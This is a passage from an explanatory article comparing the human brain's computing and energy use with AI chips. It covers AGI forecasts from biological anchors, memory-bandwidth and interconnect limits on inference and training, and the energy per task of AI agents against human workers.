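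|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | chip 19 times better |
| Moravec in 1998; Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | chip twice as good |
| Carlsmith, central guess | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | brain 5 times better |
| Kurzweil in 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | brain 100 times better |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | brain 500 times better |

The break-even point is about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well inside the range of reasonable estimates for the brain, so the data don't settle whether silicon or the brain does more computing per joule. The data favoured the brain more strongly when Carlsmith wrote, because the V100 performed about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, less than even his lowest estimate implies for the brain. Newer chips fall within the range implied for the brain, and Rubin would also do so at 16-bit precision.

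The table also compares a chip at its peak with a brain at its average firing rate. In the earlier example of a Rubin GPU serving a single conversation, the chip did only about 2 × 10¹⁰ useful FLOP per joule if it drew full power, which is lower than every row in the table. Counting the 80 watts that the rest of the body uses as part of the brain's power use would divide the brain's figures by five. Neither correction is large enough to settle the comparison, because the estimates span a factor of 10,000.

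### Does the comparison mean anything?

Max, a commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, argued that FLOP and synaptic operations are "fundamentally incomparable". We can check a machine's FLOP/s from outside by giving it pairs of numbers and counting the correct answers, but no such test exists for synaptic operations. A person who takes the FLOP/s test scores under 0.008 FLOP/s, because multiplying two long decimals takes minutes. The brain uses 20 watts, so Rubin is more than 10¹⁶ times as efficient on this test, but we can learn almost nothing about thinking from that ratio.

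Carlsmith largely agrees. He compares the question to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. People can build bridges from bricks, but the question has no answer until someone explains what the comparison is for. Chips raise the same difficulty. A V100 performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, yet simulating the chip transistor by transistor would take far more FLOP/s, and nobody would call the larger number its real computing power. The ratios in the table are therefore best read as comparing a brain with a chip that runs a model of a brain at some chosen level of detail, not as measuring how efficiently each one thinks.

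The estimates can still give an upper bound on the computing needed to match a brain. If a model that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s can do everything a brain does, then 10¹⁷ is enough, even if the model works nothing like a brain and a better design might need far less. Today's hardware easily exceeds this bound. Six Rubin GPUs have a combined peak above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Even 10²¹ FLOP/s, the level Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough, would take about 57,000 of them and 100 megawatts, and the Colossus 2 data centre has nearly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Max's objection doesn't apply to this argument, and he too thinks the hardware for AGI very likely exists already.

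The bound covers only the arithmetic needed to run a finished system, not the computation needed to train one. A machine also needs enough memory and fast enough connections to perform that arithmetic at the required speed. If brains rely on something that the neuroscience models omit, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s might not be enough.

An estimate of the brain's computing doesn't set a minimum for machines, because another method may need less. Byrnes offers a rough comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If the brain is equivalent to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the tenth of the cortex that handles language spends 0.3 seconds on a thought, the thought uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP. GPT-3 uses about a tenth of that to process a token and learn from it. But if the brain is equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/s, the two are about equal. It is also unclear whether one token amounts to a thought. Christiano expects that for some human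 tasks, the brain's method is close to the best possible and uses most of the brain's resources. If he is right, a machine that matched people at every task would need nearly as much computing as a brain. Carlsmith didn't investigate this claim, which is probably the most important one for deriving a minimum from the brain.

Sandberg goes further and doubts that AI's energy needs have much to do with the brain's. He was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would draw over 10 terawatts, and that chips would need about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at the 25 or so nanojoules per operation that the world's computers then averaged. That is more than most estimates for the brain. A good GPU of the time used 0.04 nanojoules per operation,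 which cuts the power to 16 gigawatts. At Rubin's peak efficiency, the same work takes 41 megawatts.

His main point is that a machine may not have to do that work. Most of the brain's operations serve to represent things in neurons, and a program might handle the higher-level ideas directly. Artificial networks can also use mathematics that cells can't easily carry out, such as inverting a large matrix to find the best connection strengths. Sandberg tried to calculate a minimum from the information that neurons discard. In one simple model, each spike loses about one bit. Erasing that much information across the whole brain would take less than a billionth of a watt, which is too low a bound to rule anything out.

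Sandberg's argument is a good answer to the claim that the brain's wattage proves AI must use a lot of energy, but it doesn't show that AI will use little. The compressed, direct methods he describes were known to work for narrow tasks such as sorting, and he concedes that nobody can say how much energy thinking requires until someone understands intelligence.

### Turning the brain into a date

Forecasters have used brain estimates anyway, because they had few alternatives. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. By his own measure, he was right about the hardware. In 2020 a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but AI that matched people did not arrive with it.

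Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, built a more careful forecast in 2020, known as "biological anchors". The writer Scott Alexander set out its method in *Biological Anchors*. In outline:

1. Estimate how much computing a brain does.
2. Estimate how much it would take, with current methods, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Lower that figure each year as algorithms improve.
4. Find the year when falling prices and growing budgets make the training run affordable.

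Step 2 is much harder than it looks. A brain equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, about three times as many as GPT-3's training took. GPT-4's training took more, about 10²⁵, and GPT-4 wasn't AGI. Cotra averaged several anchors, the largest of which counted the computing done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. She also varied the length of the tasks the AI would have to plan for, from seconds to years. Her median date for AGI was around 2053.

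In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander revisited the forecast and found that the strange-looking anchors had distorted it little. AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, so the anchor with the shortest horizon was too low, and the one that required planning over years was probably too high. The plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the average of them all, and using it alone barely changes the result.

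The large error was in the speed of progress. Cotra expected effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they were becoming three times as efficient each year. Her main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards AGI would be slower, since nobody could optimise for it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image recogniser was an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

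Growth this fast makes the brain estimate less important. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the computing required moves the date by about one year. Going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, therefore moves it by about four years, compared with seven at the growth rate Cotra expected. When the analyst John Crox put updated growth figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI. That agrees with many current forecasts, but AGI hasn't arrived, so the date is still untested.

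Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could have built an airliner in 1900 by spending more. Alexander finds no such new paradigm so far. The closest candidate is the models that arrived around 2024 and use extra computing on each answer, which he considers too small a change to count. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050 either way, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would find better ones first. That conclusion has held up better than Cotra's date. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs. He was mainly worried about Moore's Law, but he also pointed out, correctly, that the evidence on algorithms was thin.

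Cotra had judged machine-learning algorithms to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times, worse than the brain. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander later relays a criticism from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of the evidence for that figure came from comparing human inventions with nature in general, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The same comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, however good the algorithms were by then. Alexander was struck by this and asked whether everyone had missed it. If Schneider-Joseph is right, the part of the forecast that held up best has little basis in measurements comparing brains with neural networks.

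## Limits measured in chips and clusters

A machine with enough FLOP/s to match a brain can't use them unless data arrives from memory in time. Fetching a number from memory takes much more time and energy than doing arithmetic with it, so engineers try to use each number many times per fetch. Some jobs allow more of this reuse than others, so memory is a tight limit in some uses of AI and hardly a limit in others.

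### The energy needed to fetch a number

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the energy use of language models by counting every operation and every byte moved. It multiplies these counts by the energy per operation and per byte, as measured in earlier tests on NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020. Its predictions for that chip were within 3 to 7% of the measured totals on average. The table converts the paper's figures to 16-bit numbers.

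| | Energy (picojoules) | Equivalent in operations |
|---|---|---|
| One operation in a matrix unit | 0.7 | 1 |
| Fetching a number from memory inside the same core | 25 | 36 |
| From the cache that all cores share | 75 | 108 |
| Over a link from another GPU | 128 | 183 |
| From main memory beside the chip | 210 | 300 |

The figure for the link excludes the energy needed to read the number from the other GPU's memory. Main memory here means high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The memory itself uses only about a third of the 210 picojoules. The rest is used to move the number across the GPU to the unit that needs it.

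The ratio of the energy used by a fetch from main memory to that used by an operation hasn't improved much. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives figures for the newer H100 that imply a ratio of 360. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites measurements of much older chips, in which the ratio was 325 to 650. Comparisons between kinds of memory are less consistent. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts main memory at about 100 times the energy of on-chip memory, whereas the A100 figures give a factor of 8 for memory inside the core. The larger ratio probably refers to smaller memories closer to the arithmetic units.

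Chips spend less energy fetching data if they reuse what they fetch. Google's TPUs pass numbers through a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units, so each number is used in more than 100 operations. According to Jouppi's *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), this cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. The matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar advantage. On NVIDIA's A100, an operation takes 18 times as much energy on the general-purpose units, which lack this advantage, as on the matrix units.

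When a chip reuses each number enough times, moving data takes only a small share of the energy. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured NVIDIA's B200 GPU multiplying two square tables with 8,192 numbers on each side. Each number takes part in 8,192 multiplications, and data movement took only 17.9% of the energy. It still slowed the chip down, because the B200 was running at its power limit and had to lower its clock speed to stay there. The researchers' own version, rearranged to move less data, took slightly more clock cycles but finished about 5% sooner than the best version in NVIDIA's library.

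Generating text for one user allows much less reuse, because each parameter is used in only two operations each time it is read from memory. By the A100's figures, fetching the parameter takes 210 picojoules and the arithmetic takes 1.4, a ratio of 150 to 1. With 150 conversations in a batch, fetching and arithmetic take equal energy.

### How fast a chip can run

A simple rule gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a given job:

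Speed = the lesser of (1) peak arithmetic and (2) memory bandwidth × operations per byte

A job's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it reads from memory. The chip's speed is limited by its peak or by its memory bandwidth multiplied by the arithmetic intensity, whichever is lower. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) applies this rule to a version of the H100 with a peak of 835 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and a bandwidth of 3.9 TB/s. The two limits are equal at 214 operations per byte. When a model with 16-bit parameters serves a single conversation, the chip does one operation per byte, so it can reach only 3.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 0.5% of its peak.

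A chip can process 2,000 tokens of a prompt together because the whole text is available from the start. It then does about 2,000 operations for each byte of parameters, and the speed of its arithmetic becomes the limit. When the model writes its answer, however, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect with two older language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, which are about the same size and need about the same total arithmetic. GPT-2 took far longer on the same processor because it generates one token at a time, while BERT processes a whole text at once.

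Real systems often fall short even of what the rule allows. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (*RPU*, 2026) ran a model with 70 billion parameters on four H100s, handling 32 conversations at once. The chips drew 90% of their maximum power while reading prompts and 34% while writing. During writing they also used only 32% of their memory bandwidth, so neither arithmetic nor bandwidth limited their speed. Much of the time went to delays, such as those from starting each small calculation and passing results between chips. In separate tests, an H100 reached its full bandwidth only on blocks of data larger than about a gigabyte, and few of the tables inside a language model are that big.

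The arithmetic units sometimes do useless work while they wait. They process blocks of a fixed size, and when a chip has too few conversations to fill a block, it fills the rest with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running a small model did up to 64 times as many operations as it needed, and that this wasted work could account for a fifth of the energy the chip used above its idle level.

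### Arithmetic has grown faster than memory

Computer scientists have warned since at least 1990 that memory is falling behind processors in speed, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1995. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server chips rose about 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold.

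Geometry explains part of the gap. A chip does arithmetic across its whole area, but its connections to memory run along its edges. Doubling a chip's width and height gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge length for memory connections.

Recent chips have narrowed the difference in growth rates. The table compares the long-run trend with the change from NVIDIA's H100 (2022) to its Rubin GPU (2026). The H100 figures are from Wccftech.

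| | Trend per two years (Gholami and colleagues) | H100 | Rubin | Growth per two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (8-bit for the two chips) | 3.0× | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3.0× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4× |
| Links to nearby chips | 1.4× | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.8× |

Arithmetic speed has kept growing at its old rate, while memory and link bandwidth have grown faster than before. (Wccftech lists higher launch figures for Rubin, 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for links, which put their growth at 2.6× and 2.0×.) At 16-bit precision, memory bandwidth has even grown faster than arithmetic. Rubin does about four times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 and has nearly six times the memory bandwidth. Much of the recent growth in headline FLOP/s has come from using numbers with fewer bits.

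Google's chips followed the older pattern more closely. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* reports that Ironwood can do ten times as much training arithmetic as the earlier TPU v5p, with half of that gain coming from the move to 8-bit numbers. Its memory bandwidth is 2.7 times as high, and its links to other chips are only 12% faster.

Rapid gains in memory bandwidth have been expensive. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers 16 times the bandwidth it did in 2013. But HBM's price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary memory fell. A surge in demand then raised all memory prices in 2026. The density of memory chips is also growing more slowly. A fourfold increase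 used to take three to six years, and the latest one will take more than ten.

### A model the size of a brain

The lower estimate for the number of synapses in a human brain is 10¹⁴. Suppose an AI model has that many parameters, each stored in one byte, and runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, the generation before Rubin. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth for this GPU, and its peak at 8-bit precision is 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

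- Chips needed to hold the model: 10¹⁴ bytes ÷ 288 GB = 347
- Time to read it once: 288 GB ÷ 8 TB/s = 36 milliseconds
- Time for the arithmetic: 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP ÷ (347 × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 0.12 milliseconds

A single copy of the model can write about 28 tokens a second, as much as about 11 fast typists, even though the arithmetic units do useful work only 0.3% of the time. Rubin GPUs have the same memory capacity and would read the model in 15 milliseconds.

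A single copy compares much worse with a brain on power use. At up to 1,400 watts per chip, the 347 chips draw as much as 486 kilowatts, enough for 24,000 brains. They would draw less while waiting for data from memory, perhaps a third as much if they were like the H100s in Adiletta's test.

Ten copies run as a batch produce ten times as many tokens from the same 36-millisecond reading. At about 312 copies, the arithmetic also takes 36 milliseconds, and the system produces 8,700 tokens a second using 1.6 kilowatts per copy. Adding more copies beyond that only slows them all down. In the earlier example of a smaller model on one chip, memory filled up long before this point. It wouldn't here, because the parameters take up so much more space than the conversations. If each copy needs 10 GB for its own text, 312 copies fill only 11 more chips.

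Running a single copy of a model this large is expensive, but the cost per copy is fairly low when many copies run together and share one set of weights. Brains can't save in this way because two people can't share one set of synapses.

Whether adding chips makes each copy faster depends on how the operator divides the model. The 36-millisecond figure assumes that every layer is spread across all the chips, so that they all read at once. With ten times as many chips, each holds a tenth as much and finishes in 3.6 milliseconds. If each chip instead holds a different group of layers, a token has to pass through the chips in turn and wait 36 milliseconds at each, for a total of 12.5 seconds.

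But chips that share a layer have to combine their results before starting the next one. If the model has 100 layers with two such exchanges in each, and every exchange takes 9 microseconds (a figure from a study of training discussed below), the exchanges add 1.8 milliseconds per token, regardless of the number of chips.

| Chips | Reading | Exchanges | Tokens per second for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
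| 347 | 36 ms | 1.8 ms | 26 |
| 3,470 | 3.6 ms | 1.8 ms | 185 |
| 34,700 | 0.36 ms | 1.8 ms | 463 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 ms | 556 |

The last tenfold increase in chips makes the system only 2.5 times as fast, because communication between chips is now the main limit. Even these speeds are optimistic. In the second row, each chip holds only about 0.3 GB of a layer, too little for an H100 to reach its full memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes racks in which 72 Rubin GPUs behave like one accelerator. At that size, even the smallest of these systems would fill five racks, and communication between racks would use slower links.

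Most large models now read only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many blocks of parameters (the "experts"), and a small program called a router picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts. If the model in the example used a fiftieth of its parameters for each token, a single copy would read 2 TB instead of 100 TB, which would take 0.7 milliseconds. Including the exchanges, it could write about 400 tokens a second on the original 347 chips.

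The saving is smaller for a batch, because different tokens use different experts. If the router chose at random, 50 copies would together use about 64% of the model, and 312 copies would use nearly all of it. With 312 copies, each expert would serve only about six, and it would take around 15,600 copies to keep the arithmetic units busy. The whole model must still fit in memory. A mixture of experts therefore cuts the arithmetic fiftyfold but leaves the number of chips unchanged, and it makes memory and communication more important relative to arithmetic.

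### Splitting up a training run

Memory is less of a problem in training, because the developer has all the text in advance and can process millions of tokens in one batch. The difficulty is dividing the work among many thousands of chips. In each training step, the chips must process one batch and adjust every parameter before starting the next batch. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to split up a step.

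| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What they have to exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A whole copy of the model and a share of the batch | Adjustments to all the parameters, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, several times in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Results for the next group of layers |
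| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's data, sent to the right expert |

All four forms of parallelism involve waiting. Data-parallel copies of the model learn from different examples, so they must average their adjustments to stay identical. To do this, each copy has to receive nearly two numbers for every parameter in the model. Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications across chips, and no chip can continue until it has the partial sums from all the others.

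In a pipeline, the last group of chips has nothing to do until the first results reach it, so engineers cut the batch into smaller pieces and send them through one after another. With p groups and m pieces, the share of time lost is (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m). Eight groups with 32 pieces lose 18%. A newer schedule can fill the gaps with work that would otherwise come later, but it needs about twice the memory.

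Large clusters combine several methods of dividing work among chips, because each method becomes less efficient as it is scaled up. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the most efficient way to use 16 times as many chips is roughly to double the number of data-parallel copies of the model, double the number of pipeline stages and split each layer into four times as many slices.

### How large can a training run get?

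Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph's model of training starts from the fact that the layers within a training step must run in order, and so must the steps themselves. More chips can do more work in parallel, but they can't start a layer before the previous one has finished.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The adjustments in each step are estimates from a sample of text, and once the sample is large enough to make them accurate, more text adds little. By a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier research, a batch of the "critical" size gets half the improvement of an infinitely large one, and a batch nine times that size gets 90%.

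They use these assumptions to work out the largest model without experts that anyone could train in three months:

1. A model with 100 layers has two matrix multiplications in each, which have to run forwards and then backwards. That makes 400 stages in a row.
2. Each stage takes at least 9 microseconds. About half is the shortest time in which an A100 can do any matrix multiplication with standard software, and the rest is delay in the network. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
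3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens each, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. A widely used rule says that the most efficient model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, which gives 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in all.

Beyond that size, buying more chips adds nothing. Utilisation falls much earlier, because networks run short of bandwidth before delays matter. For H100s in groups of eight, the model predicts that utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The developer can still train a larger model at that point by accepting that more of the hardware will sit idle. The threshold depends on the hardware:

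| Hardware | Utilisation falls beyond |
|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links between all chips instead of only within groups | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote, the lowest of these thresholds was about a hundred times larger than any training run up to then. It is now within reach of a single site, as the Colossus 2 data centre could do about 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations in three months at its full 8-bit peak. But since 2024, groups of 72 closely linked chips have also replaced groups of eight, which is a step towards the third row of the table.

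The predictions are very sensitive to the assumptions. The hard stop rises with the square of the batch size and falls with the square of the number of layers, so a model with half as many layers could use four times as much computing. The limits also rise with the square of the training time, so a developer who wants to finish in one month instead of three faces limits one-ninth as high. The batch size is probably the most uncertain input. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of the total computing, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported faster growth, closer to the cube root. If that held for very large models, utilisation would stay high up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and the hard stop could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

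The model ignores broken chips and assumes that work divides evenly among the experts, so real clusters will do somewhat worse. Even so, money may well run out before clusters reach their limits, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Training across several sites

The four methods differ in how good a connection they need. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data every few microseconds or milliseconds, so the chips have to be closely linked. Data-parallel copies exchange adjustments only once per step, so they can be in different cities.

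Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with 10¹² parameters and send each other 16-bit adjustments every ten seconds. Each site has to receive 2 TB per step, or 0.2 TB a second, which is comparable to the bandwidth one Rubin GPU has for communication outside its rack. The signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, which hardly matters when a step lasts ten seconds. But longer steps mean fewer steps in a given time, so this arrangement only works while the training run is well below the limits in the table.

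Microsoft says it wants to train models across regions, and it plans to build several Fairwater systems for this. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, describes the Fairwater design as a 450-megawatt system that connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network. Microsoft's plans don't show how well training across regions works.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason through problems, needs even less coordination. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which separate copies of the model can do without communicating. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text. Sending the copies new parameters from time to time is a bigger transfer, but they can keep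 working with slightly old ones until the new ones arrive.

This eases the limit on communication but makes the memory bottleneck more important, because the copies are writing text. Chips use their arithmetic units least efficiently for that task unless the batches are large.

Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's training clusters before joining the data-storage company VAST, goes further and argues that developers no longer need giant clusters. His main example is a very large model that OpenAI trained on a huge new system and released in February 2025. It cost 15 times as much per token as the company's main model, and OpenAI had withdrawn it by July. He infers from release dates and public statements that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older machine. He also found, in about two dozen recent training runs, that developers were training medium-sized models for hours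 or days, when they might once have spent months on a single huge model.

The evidence is thin, since OpenAI has published little about the hardware, and Lockwood describes the talk as partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly opinion. Finishing a month's training in three days also still takes a large cluster. But if he is even partly right, progress depends less on the size of a single synchronised run, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits matter less for AGI than they seemed to in 2024.

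### Remedies

When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding another resource can help more than adding bandwidth. Karfakis and colleagues used their energy model to compare upgrades to a cluster of 144 A100s running DeepSeek-V3. With nothing else changed, doubling the memory capacity, bandwidth or arithmetic speed saved at most 6% of the energy per token. When they also used the energy model to choose new batch sizes and a new division of the work, doubling the bandwidth saved 26% and doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31%, because faster arithmetic let the cluster handle larger batches without keeping users waiting too long. For training, extra memory capacity helped most.

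Stacked memory has produced the clearest results of any remedy so far, accounting for most of the bandwidth growth from the H100 to Rubin. Ma and Patterson of Google think designers should now put processors underneath or right beside the stacks. They estimate that putting processors in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three. The processors would have to run slowly to keep the stack cool, but this matters less for generating text, which needs little arithmetic.

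They also propose stacks of flash memory, the kind used in phones. Each stack would hold 512 GB, over ten times as much as the HBM4 stack they compare it with, at the same bandwidth. With eight stacks on each chip, 25 chips could hold the brain-sized model instead of 347. But reading the whole model would take 313 milliseconds, so a copy that used every parameter for each token would generate only three tokens a second. Flash suits a mixture of experts much better, because each token needs only some of the parameters. If it needed a fiftieth of them, the reading would take about 6 milliseconds. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it could store the model's parameters but not the constantly changing data of its conversations.

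Adiletta and colleagues propose making the stacks smaller instead. About 74% of the energy in an HBM stack is used to move data along wires inside it, and a smaller stack has shorter wires. Their design would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, compared with 3.44 for the HBM of 2023, but each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much. A system of many small chips with this memory would generate text up to 45 times faster than H100s with the same total power. These results come from a simulation, and nobody has built the chip.

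Other companies have tried to do without separate memory chips. A Groq chip that NVIDIA now sells alongside Rubin keeps its data in about 500 MB of on-chip memory, with a bandwidth of around 80 TB/s according to Hashrate Index. It can read its entire memory in about 6 microseconds. But the brain-sized model would need 200,000 of these chips, and exchanging data between them would take far longer than reading it from memory. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and its competitor Cerebras both had to add external memory when language models outgrew their chips.

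Computing inside the memory chips would avoid most of the data movement. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* puts the energy for an operation on data in a conventional server at 3,010 picojoules, of which 3,000 are used to move the data. It puts the total at 170 picojoules for a memory chip with built-in processors, about 18 times less, even though the arithmetic takes twice as much energy. Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have all made memory of this kind. Ma and Patterson found it hard to use for large language models, because the software has to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to interact. The brain-sized model would need at least 1.5 million pieces. Ma and Patterson prefer to put processors on separate chips close to the memory, where each piece could be up to 1,000 times larger.

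Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. Each unit stores its connection strengths where it uses them, as a synapse does, and sends a signal only when it fires. In principle this saves the most energy when few units are active at once. An ordinary chip can get part of that saving by running a mixture-of-experts model, which leaves most of its parameters unread. Ma and Patterson don't include neuromorphic designs among their four priorities for language models.

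Optical links provide more bandwidth between chips over longer distances. NVIDIA's newest network switch, which has its optical parts in the same package as the switching chip, carries 102.4 trillion bits a second, according to Hashrate Index. But optical links do little to reduce the delay of starting a calculation or passing a message through a switch. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, fast links between all the chips raise the size of an efficient training run about 20-fold, while fast links combined with delays ten times shorter raise it about 2,500-fold.

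## What AI systems in use cost against human work

Comparing AI systems with human workers requires measuring the electricity, money and time each uses on a real task, because hardware specifications don't give these totals. For tasks that AI systems can already do, they usually cost much less than people. The difference in energy use is smaller, and it depends heavily on what each total includes.

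### Energy per answer and per task

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) gathers 134 published estimates of the electricity AI uses and adjusts them to cover the same equipment: the accelerators, the servers around them, and cooling. The table shows how long a person would take to use the same energy, counting either the brain at 20 watts or the whole body at 100. One watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules.

| Work | Electricity | Range | Brain | Whole body |
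|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| A developer's day of coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

A chatbot uses less energy than a brain on any question that would take a person more than about a minute to answer. The estimates for short answers are fairly reliable. Google measured 0.24 Wh for a typical prompt to its Gemini app, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT, and three outside estimates were similar. Counting only the active accelerators would have lowered Google's figure to 0.10 Wh.

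The energy figures for agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser, are much less reliable. They come from two people who logged their own use and multiplied the number of tokens by an estimated energy per token. An agent's energy use is hard to estimate mainly because it rereads its whole history at every step. Providers cache the results of earlier reading to reduce the computation, but none has disclosed how much energy a reread token takes. In the coding work that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examined, 94.8% of the tokens were rereads. Counting them raised the energy estimate to about 25 times what a standard calculator gave.

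AI compares less favorably with people in direct measurements of agents. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a computer with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs drew 1,406 watts on average while running one coding agent at a time, and that readings from the GPUs alone missed about 44% of this. The computer used as much power as 70 brains, so the agent would have to finish a task more than 70 times as fast as a person to use less energy than the person's brain. A commercial provider should use less energy per task, because it can serve many users in one batch.

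Using less energy per token doesn't always reduce the energy needed to complete a task. Storing a model's parameters as 4-bit numbers generally saves energy on each token, but *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that the agent may then need many more tokens to finish. In the worst case, a completed task took 3.5 times as much energy.

### A day's physics

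Research calculations in theoretical physics allow a fuller comparison, because both the human time and the machine's token use are known. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. One problem is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it, and other experts would have needed several days.

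OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors were in the experts' solutions.

Nobody has published Astra's energy use per token. Bahi's database includes one analyst's estimates for coding agents, which give a rough figure for all 50 problems:

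- Fresh input: 2.93 million tokens × 390 Wh per million = 1,143 Wh
- Reread input: 33.55 million tokens × 39 Wh per million = 1,308 Wh
- Output: 0.92 million tokens × 1,950 Wh per million = 1,794 Wh
- Total: 4,245 Wh, or 85 Wh per problem

Over an eight-hour day, a physicist's brain uses 160 Wh and the whole body 800 Wh. By this estimate, Astra used about half as much energy as the brain and a tenth as much as the body.

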